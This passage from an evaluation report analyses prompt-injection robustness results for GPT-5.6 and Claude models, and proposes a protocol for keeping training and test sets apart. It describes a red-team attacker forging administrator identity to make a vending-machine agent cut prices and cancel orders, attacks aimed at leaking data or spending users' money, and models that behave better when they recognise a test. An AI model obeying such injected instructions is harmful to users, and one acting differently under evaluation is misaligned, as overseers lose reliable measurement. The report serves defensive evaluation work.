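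GPT-Red has also attacked a live system. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, which the company Andon Labs built. The agent sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers on Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then used forged information to pose as a trusted administrator and achieved all three of its goals on the real system:

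- cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents
- ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents
- cancelling another customer's order

This was a test of the attacker, and it gives no success rate for GPT-5.6. It shows that an attack developed in a simulation can succeed against a real agent, even when the attacker does not know exactly how that agent works. Simulated environments can therefore produce attacks for training that are relevant outside the simulation.

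### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, the security company that makes Shade, organised the competition behind OpenAI's last two tests. GPT-5.6 looks worse on a benchmark from a later round. Anthropic published those results in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. It had helped build the benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and other model developers.

Participants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. They tried to cause harm that would be hard to undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files or spending the user's money. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks, about 40 per scenario, that tended to work on several models. The score is the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts.

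| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against Sol and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 38% chance of succeeding against Sol at least once in 15 attempts. The actual figure was 20.0%, which is another sign that successes cluster in some scenarios.

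At first sight, 20.0% seems to contradict OpenAI's results. The tests differ in almost every respect:

| | OpenAI's red-teaming exercise | OpenAI's replay of human attacks | Gray Swan benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Attacks | Written by GPT-Red and revised during the test | Existing human attacks | Existing human attacks that worked on several models |
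| Scenarios | From the late 2025 competition | From the late 2025 competition | 28 newer ones |
| Measure | Success per attempt | Share of attacks resisted | Chance of success within 15 attempts |
| Result for GPT-5.6 | Under 4% | 100% | 20.0% (Sol) |

OpenAI's figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, so the closest Gray Swan figure is the 3.1% for a single attempt. The two are compatible, but one might expect GPT-Red to succeed much more often than the stored Gray Swan attacks, since only GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 may have become especially good at resisting GPT-Red, or the Gray Swan attacks may be harder to resist because the organisers selected ones that worked widely.

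In OpenAI's exercise, GPT-5.6 was more resistant than every earlier model tested. But on the Gray Swan benchmark, the figure fell only from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One would expect this pattern if much of the latest improvement were specific to GPT-Red's attacks.

The benchmark has only 28 scenarios, however, so its scores are imprecise. If success depended entirely on the scenario and all scenarios counted equally, the standard error of a 20% result would be about 7.6 percentage points. The difference between the two models is more reliable than either score alone because both faced the same attacks, but the benchmark could still miss a real gain of a few points. GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the comparison does not measure the whole programme's effect.

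The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is too large to attribute easily to chance. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. That difference would tend to make Claude look worse, so it cannot explain Claude's lead.

The choice of attacks might explain part of it. An attack that fools many models probably exploits a weakness they share. If Claude models' weaknesses are less common, a collection of such attacks would contain few suited to them, and someone targeting Opus 5 specifically could do better than 2.0%. Relatedly, Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not comparable because participants had attacked that model when creating the collection.

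### One model, several levels of resistance

A model's resistance also depends on its surface, the kind of software it acts through. Anthropic separately tests coding, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards. The last column repeats the Gray Swan results.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
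|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 2.0% |

Mythos 5 resisted nearly all of the coding attacks, but 29.7% of the browser attacks succeeded against it. When Anthropic released the model in June, it reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan test. A customer who saw only that result would have had no reason to expect such a high rate in the browser. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four models in coding and in the browser but the least resistant on the Gray Swan benchmark.

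The attackers and the number of attempts differ between columns, so the surface alone does not explain the differences in results. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker is Shade, which combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human experts. It makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. In the browser test, the attacks come from professional red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to test it), with ten attempts at each of 129 environments.

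Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 had nearly the same coding results, but in the browser, attacks succeeded at least once in 71 of the 129 environments for Mythos 5 and in 9 for Sonnet 5. Differences in the attackers cannot by themselves explain this contrast, because both models faced the same kind of attacker on each surface. A single number for "resistance to prompt injection" would not show that the models differed in the browser but not in coding.

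None of the browser environments appeared in training, but the attack strategies may have. Some of the difference between models could therefore come from how closely their training matched the attacks.

The gap between models can also depend on how success is counted. In the browser, attempts succeeded about four times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but the number of environments with at least one success was similar, at 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. Within those environments, about four in ten attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with little more than one in ten against Sonnet 5. An attacker who finds a weakness in Opus 5 can therefore exploit it more reliably than one who finds a weakness in Sonnet 5.

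Extended reasoning lowered the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. A developer who measured the effect only in coding would conclude that extended reasoning protects the model, and might then turn it on for browser use, making the model less safe.

These tables leave out utility under attack, so a model that abandoned its task when it noticed an injection would score as well as one that completed the task.

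### How Shade's practice affects the scores

Shade is optimised on the scenarios later used in the test. For coding, Anthropic reports that it optimised the attacker on the 40 scenarios against earlier models, then used it against the newest models in the same scenarios. This attacker-side overlap affects the score in two opposite ways.

Familiarity with the scenarios makes the test harder for the model, and Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive towards the attacker for this reason.

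The test is easier for a new model if the attacker trained against older ones. Suppose Shade has learned that Opus 4.8 obeys instructions disguised as warnings from a software tool. If Opus 5 recognises that disguise, Shade's training is less useful, even if a slightly different disguise would work. An attacker trained against Opus 5 might have found the disguise that works.

Coding attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was among the models Shade was trained against, some of that gap exists because Shade's attacks were better adapted to the older model. It would be fairer to train a separate attacker against each model with the same amount of compute, as Peng and colleagues did when they compared training methods.

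The coding results for Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 are all between 0.3% and 0.6%, and their order may mean little. Each rate comes from 8,000 attempts, but these cover only 40 scenarios. Shade succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios against Opus 5, 8 against Mythos 5 and 7 against Sonnet 5, so a few different scenarios could change the ranking. The gap between these three and Opus 4.8, against which Shade succeeded in 23 scenarios, is more reliable.

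### Safeguards around the model

Customers rarely use the bare model that these tests measure. Anthropic adds probes, which check the result of each tool call for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Some products also have an auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

Anthropic used probes as the safeguard in the coding test and auto mode in the browser test. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, first without the safeguard and then with it. All results are with extended reasoning on.

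| Model | Coding, without and with probes | Browser, without and with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 31.5%, 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 0.41% | 29.7%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 0.09% | 0.93%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 3.70%, 0% |

Safeguards outside the model provide nearly all the measured protection for Mythos 5 in a browser. Anthropic ran this test in Claude Cowork, which always uses at least the probes, so the 29.7% rate describes the model alone, not what a Cowork user would experience. A company could sell a safe browser agent built on a model that resists browser attacks poorly, as long as the safeguards work.

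A result of zero in 129 environments is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% of environments (the one-sided 95% limit, treating environments as independent). It also matters whether the red-teamers had access to auto mode while writing their attacks, because with only the bare model they would have had no chance to look for ways around the classifier.

The coding column shows that a safeguard can work well with one model and poorly with another. Probes removed about two thirds of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but hardly any of those on Mythos 5. The number of scenarios in which attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded rose from 8 to 11, probably because of chance variation between runs. The attacks that still succeed against a resistant model may be disguised so well that the probes miss them too, but this does not explain the better results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

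Safeguards against misuse can make injection attacks more successful. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have the same weights, but Fable has extra classifiers to prevent misuse in areas such as biology and hacking. When these classifiers flag a conversation, they can pass it to an older fallback model. In the coding test without probes, 9.26% of attack attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Anthropic found that every successful attack had worked on a fallback model, most often Opus 4.8. The same was true of most successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1.

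An injection that tells a coding agent to run a suspicious program looks a lot like a request for help with hacking, so it may be especially likely to trigger the switch to a model that is easier to fool. Training Fable 5.1 on more injections would not fix this, because the other model is the one that fails. A developer could instead stop the task or fall back to a more resistant model.

Anthropic describes the underlying model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to that date on the Gray Swan benchmark, which was part of the same round of tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in its card.

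But in tests of coding and computer use without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model evaluated. Obeying a malicious user is a different failure from obeying a third party's text against the user's wishes, so a model can get better at resisting prompt injections while getting worse at refusing harmful requests from its user.

### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8

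Browser attacks on Opus 4.8 drew attention when the model came out in May 2026. VentureBeat pointed out that its results varied by an order of magnitude between surfaces. Anthropic had removed some training since the previous model, and attacks on one surface then became much more successful.

Anthropic dropped training on business skills and adversarial agents for Opus 4.8 because that training had made the model less honest. The computer-use test has 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in 0.46% of attempts against Opus 4.7 (about 13) and 7.14% against Opus 4.8 (200). The successes against Opus 4.8 came from seven scenarios, so a single unusual scenario does not explain the rise.

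The dropped training is a plausible cause. A model that practises dealing with adversarial agents may learn to doubt what other parties tell it, and that doubt could extend to instructions on a web page. If so, some of Opus 4.7's resistance came from training that had little to do with prompt injection, and Anthropic could have removed that resistance by accident while fixing the honesty problem.

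The evidence for this is mostly the timing. Any of the other changes between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could have made computer-use attacks easier. A more capable model may also be better at carrying out the attacker's task, as Mou and colleagues found when they trained a small model without attacks. Two models are too few to separate these explanations.

In the browser tests, by contrast, attack success fell from 40.0% for Opus 4.7 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. This is only weak evidence against a general loss of resistance, because the red-teamers had developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, and the collection therefore contained many that worked on that model. A new model with equally serious but slightly different weaknesses would resist more of them. The measured success rate could therefore have fallen even if overall resistance stayed the same or declined.

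Mythos 5, at 29.7% in the later browser results, may share many of Opus 4.7's weaknesses. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 may have lost those weaknesses without becoming equally resistant to attacks designed for them. Testing each model with new attacks developed specifically against it would show how much of the improvement is real.

By July, the success rate of computer-use attacks had fallen to 0.54% for Opus 5. If Anthropic had brought back the dropped training, this recovery would fit the idea that the training protects against injection. Otherwise, it would show that a model can become resistant without that training.

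Anthropic could test this more directly by training two copies of the same model, one with adversarial agents and the other with an equal amount of ordinary practice. It could then train a new attacker against each copy and measure both copies' honesty. The results would show whether any extra resistance has to come with a loss of honesty.

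## How to train on tests and keep a valid measurement

A developer that finds a working attack can train on it or save it for testing. The case for training is strong because the purpose of testing is to protect users. Suppose an email like the one behind the resignation attack fools 30% of the agents that read it. An attacker who found the same trick and sent it to a thousand inboxes would compromise about 300 users. If training would cut the rate to 1%, a developer that withheld the email to protect a benchmark would leave about 290 more users exposed.

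Withholding the attack from training may not keep the test valid, because engineers who have seen the result will look for other ways to fix the weakness. Each time they keep a change because the score improved, the score becomes a little less reliable, as it did for Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst.

The developer can train on the scenario but must then stop using its score as evidence of resistance to new attacks. Rerunning the scenario can still confirm that the fix worked and has lasted. But the developer can't count the whole difference between the results before and after training as progress against prompt injection.

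The two positions conflict only when the developer has no other test. A developer can also keep an attack out of training temporarily. OpenAI kept the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks out of GPT-5.6's training and could train a later model on them. In the meantime, a filter outside the model can block a known attack without changing the model, although the attack is then no longer a fair test of the model and filter together. Developers should probably train immediately on any attack that criminals are already using.

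Developers have several ways to keep a useful test while training on old ones:

| Remedy | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Split by task family, such as putting all bill payments on one side | Memorised tasks and goals | Dependence on familiar tools |
| Hold out tools or whole domains | Resistance that works only in familiar settings | Attack strategies missing from both sets |
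| Replace a test when models score almost perfectly | Weaknesses that the old attacks no longer reach | Weaknesses that only newer models have |
| Generate new scenarios | Memorised scenarios | Anything the generator never produces |
| Change one feature at a time in paired scenarios | Reliance on that feature | Features that nobody thought to change |
| Use a final test only once | Lucky or over-tuned checkpoints | Models that behave better when they recognise a test |
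| Hold a live contest | Attacks that nobody had collected | Attacks that take longer than the contest to find |

### Splits, new scenarios and pairs

A developer should split the material into training and test sets early, because choices made after looking at the whole collection can shape the test too. Mou and colleagues began with 191 working environments and set aside 140 for training and 51 for testing. After the split, they discarded environments without a usable place for an attack, which left 60 for training and 28 for testing. No environment is in both sets. But a language model built all of them from tasks in the same two datasets, so the test can't reveal weaknesses in kinds of work that those datasets lack.

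New attacks are easier to generate than new environments. Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo writes new attacks for AgentDojo's existing environments, so it can expose a defence that learned the wording of old attacks, but not one that depends on familiar environments such as AgentDojo's simulated bank.

Held-out environments can also reveal that cheating learned in training has spread. While training the model behind Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in environments held out of training. The faulty environments would have scored the guessing as success. Anthropic audited all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

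Paired scenarios can make a small test more informative. Suppose attacks succeed in 40 of 200 original scenarios and in 56 of the same 200 after rewording. If these were two unrelated sets, the difference between 20% and 28% could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.06). But the pairs contain more information:

| Result | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions succeed | 36 |
| Only the original succeeds | 4 |
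| Only the reworded version succeeds | 20 |
| Neither succeeds | 140 |

If rewording made no difference, the 24 pairs with different results should split about evenly. Assuming the pairs are independent, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would then occur only about once in 650 tests. As with any reworded attack, the developer still needs the untrained agent's results for comparison.

### Replacing a test that has become too easy

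Anthropic introduced its browser test with Claude Opus 4.5 and has updated it as newer models learned to resist the attacks. By May 2026, almost no attacks in the existing version succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. For a new version, Anthropic had professional red-teamers develop attacks against Opus 4.7 in more complex web environments, then selected 129 environments that it had kept out of the training of every model tested. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded on this version, so the near-zero score had depended heavily on the old attacks.

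Anthropic also ran older models on the new version, which is necessary because scores from different versions are not comparable. But the new attacks have also begun to become outdated. By September, the test had 110 environments, and Anthropic was still using attacks found against Opus 4.7 and had dropped the word "adaptive" from its description of the test.

The benchmark from Gray Swan's public competitions has changed too. In June, Anthropic announced that it would replace the older version because Claude models had been close to the best possible score for several releases. The replacement had 28 scenarios at first and 37 by September. An attacker's chance of beating Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% on the July version and 4.8% on the September one. Anthropic also stopped publishing scores for models that the contestants had attacked directly, since attacks tailored to a model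 tend to work better on it.

Replacing only the attacker produced a larger change. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, from Anthropic's September results with extended reasoning on and no probes.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
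| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 went from second most resistant to least resistant, although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. Some of these failures were by the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 by the stronger attacker went through Opus 4.8, but some attacks beat Opus 5 and Fable 5 directly.

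The stronger attacker also practised on the test scenarios, and Anthropic treats the result as a stress test, not a forecast of real attacks. Still, the 2.68% figure reflected the earlier attacker's limits as much as Opus 5's resistance, so it would have been weak evidence that the model needed no more training.

### A live contest

For the May release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week bug bounty, a contest that pays people for finding flaws. Expert red-teamers attacked models from several companies in 12 scenarios, four each for coding, browser use and other tools. The organisers hid the models' identities, which made it harder for attackers to look up tricks for a particular model or focus on one company's models. Each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could inflate the count by repeating a trick.

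Anthropic removed its product safeguards from Claude for the contest, while other companies' models ran in their normal configuration, which may include safeguards. Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7 but more resistant than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all comparable models from other companies.

A second contest in June used 11 new scenarios, with computer use in place of browsing. Anthropic reports these success rates:

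| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded | Attacks per success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | about 530 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | about 530 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | about 70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | about 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% | about 15 |

These rates measure how hard it was to find a working attack, not how reliably the attack works afterwards. Someone who succeeds on the fifth try adds four failures and one success, even if the same attack would then work every time.

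In computer use, 0.07% of the contestants' attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with 7.14% of Shade's attempts. Shade optimises its attacks on the test scenarios, as a criminal with a copy of the target system could, while the contestants had a week with unfamiliar scenarios. The scenarios also differed, so practice may not explain the whole hundredfold gap.

A contest can include only models available at the time. The June round left out Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn because of a US export-control directive. When Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic was still setting up its bounty, so customers could use the model before there were any results. Once the organisers collect the winning attacks into a benchmark, those attacks are fixed, as in any other static benchmark.

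### What developers disclose

Anthropic's broadest statement about overlap between training and evaluation is in the alignment sections of its system cards, which cover behaviour such as deception and undermining safeguards. In May, Anthropic wrote that none of the evaluations there share "tooling, prompts, or fine-grained scenario designs" with its training. A footnote exempts its review of the model's behaviour during training. In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic added "Except where clearly marked" to the start of the sentence, and it kept those words in the September card.

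This policy rules out a lot of overlap, but scenarios with different details can still share a domain or a kind of trap. It also does not cover the prompt-injection tests, which are in a different section. There, Anthropic states that the browser environments were new to the models. For the coding and computer-use tests, it explains how the attacker practised, but not whether Claude trained on the same scenarios.

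According to the May card, the coding attacker trained only against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, so its high success rate against Opus 4.8 did not come from training against that model.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI are more specific about prompt injection. For each main test of GPT-5.6, they say whether the attacks, the scenarios or the whole domain were new to the model. They also disclose that GPT-Red wrote attacks for both training and testing. In its account of Gemini, Google DeepMind discloses a similar link between training and testing.

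Disclosures can contain mistakes, so it helps to have a test that the developer cannot train on by accident. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, and published a chart of scores on the public test set. In a correction dated November 24, 2025, it said that it had trained the model on both public sets, and it replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used for training.

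Keeping training and test material apart does not establish that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, a property called construct validity. Critics of the Opus 4.8 card call it unusually transparent but argue that some of its conclusions are more confident than its methods justify. The model may behave better when it recognises a test. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, also did much of the summarising and judging, and closely related models may share blind spots. New tools and prompts would not solve either problem, though injection tests with programmatic checkers avoid the problem of related judges.

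The critics also dispute Anthropic's conclusion that safeguards close the gap in injection resistance between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. The results with safeguards and extended reasoning partly support them:

| Surface | Scenarios with a successful attack, Opus 4.7 | Scenarios with a successful attack, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Browser | 12.4% | 3.9% |

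The gap remained in computer use and probably in coding, while Opus 4.8 did better in the browser. The computer-use test has only 14 scenarios, so a single success in 200 attempts can move the rate by 7.1 percentage points. Opus 4.8's rate rose by that much, from 50.0% to 57.1%, when Anthropic turned the safeguards on.

### A protocol for 100 environments

Suppose a developer has 100 environments, such as simulated banks, shops and clinics. Each has its own tools, five user tasks and four injection tasks, which gives 20 scenarios. A reasonable division would be:

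| Environments | Scenarios | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1,100 | Training |
| 15 | 300 | Choosing checkpoints and training methods |
| 30 | 600 | Final test, opened once |

Moving ten environments from training to the final test would reduce its standard error by only about 13%. The developer could then proceed as follows:

1. **Group related environments before dividing them.** Banks built from the same template all go into the same set. Half of the final environments should come from domains that appear in training, and half from domains that do not.
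2. **Give the final set to people outside the training team.** They should write its checkers separately. An outside organisation would be better still, since Anthropic reports that external evaluators caught recent incidents that its internal alignment evaluations had not.
3. **Prepare three agents.** One is the original, one gets extra training on ordinary tasks, and one gets the same amount of training with attacks included.
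4. **Choose the checkpoints on the 15 selection environments.** Keep a record of how many checkpoints and methods were compared.
5. **Fix the rules of the final test in advance.** These include the attacker, the number of attempts, the measures and the result that would delay a release. The attacker should be a different program from the one used in training. A separate copy should practise against each agent, with equal computing power, on the selection environments.
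6. **Run the final test once.** Give the attacker ten attempts at each scenario, and also run the user tasks without attacks. People should read a sample of the runs that the checkers passed, to look for harm that the programs missed.
7. **Release the final environments for training and build new ones.** The developer can then fix every weakness that the test found.

The last step is expensive but not prohibitive, because a new final test would cost roughly as much as the computing for one round of training. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $20,000 per replica website, 30 new environments would cost $600,000. Their 150 user tasks would add $30,000 to $300,000 at the rates Barber and Denain heard, not counting the injection tasks. Training on the 275 user tasks in the other 55 environments would cost $660,000 at the estimated $2,400 in computing per task.

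### How precise the final test is

Count an attack as successful in a scenario if at least one of the ten attempts works. The 600 scenarios contain less information than 600 independent ones, because an agent that fails in one simulated clinic will probably fail elsewhere in the same clinic. If results within an environment have correlation *c*, then *m* scenarios in each of *n* environments are worth about

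*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*)

independent scenarios. For a measured attack success rate of 5%, the 95% confidence interval depends heavily on *c*:

| Correlation within an environment | Equivalent independent scenarios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 3.5% to 7.0% |
| 0.05 | 308 | 3.1% to 8.0% |
| 0.2 | 125 | 2.3% to 10.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 1.2% to 19.1% |

A correlation of about 0.2 is plausible, because it is implied by the results of Peng and colleagues' token-by-token training, after which attacks succeeded in 0.5% of AgentDojo's workspace scenarios and 24.8% of its Slack scenarios. Two settings are far too few for a good estimate, so the developer should calculate the correlation from the final results.

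Adding scenarios to the same environments soon helps very little. With 30 environments and a correlation of 0.2 between scenarios in the same environment, 20 scenarios per environment are equivalent to 125 independent scenarios in total. Using 100 per environment raises that only to 144, and no number could raise it above 150. Adding environments would help much more. Even if no attack succeeds in any of the 30, the true share of similar environments with a weakness that this attacker could find might be as high as 9.5%.

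At the same correlation, the 15 selection environments provide only about as much information as 63 independent scenarios, so the highest selection score will probably be partly due to luck. The developer should therefore use the selection score to choose a checkpoint and report the final score as the measure of its performance.

To measure the effect of injection training, the developer should compare the attack-trained agent with the agent that practised ordinary tasks, environment by environment. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across 30 environments, their average has a standard error of 15 / √30 = 2.7 points. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of about 8 points. This is enough to detect a large improvement, but not to rank two agents with attack success rates of 3% and 5%.

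Comparing familiar and unfamiliar domains is harder because each half has only 15 environments. With attack success near 5% and a correlation of 0.2, the difference would have to be about 11 percentage points to have the same chance of being detected.

The developer should publish:

- which attack wording, strategies, tasks, tools, domains and checkers the final test shared with training
- how many checkpoints and training methods it compared
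- which attacker it used, what the attacker had practised on, and how many attempts it had
- attack success and utility, with and without attacks, for all three agents in every environment
- confidence intervals that account for the clustering of results within environments
- who had access to the final set before the test, and how many times anyone had run it

If the agent fails and the developer fixes it, a second run on the same 30 environments can show whether the fix worked. The developer should publish both results and label the second one a retest. To get an unbiased estimate for the repaired agent, the developer must test it on environments that nobody used to repair it.
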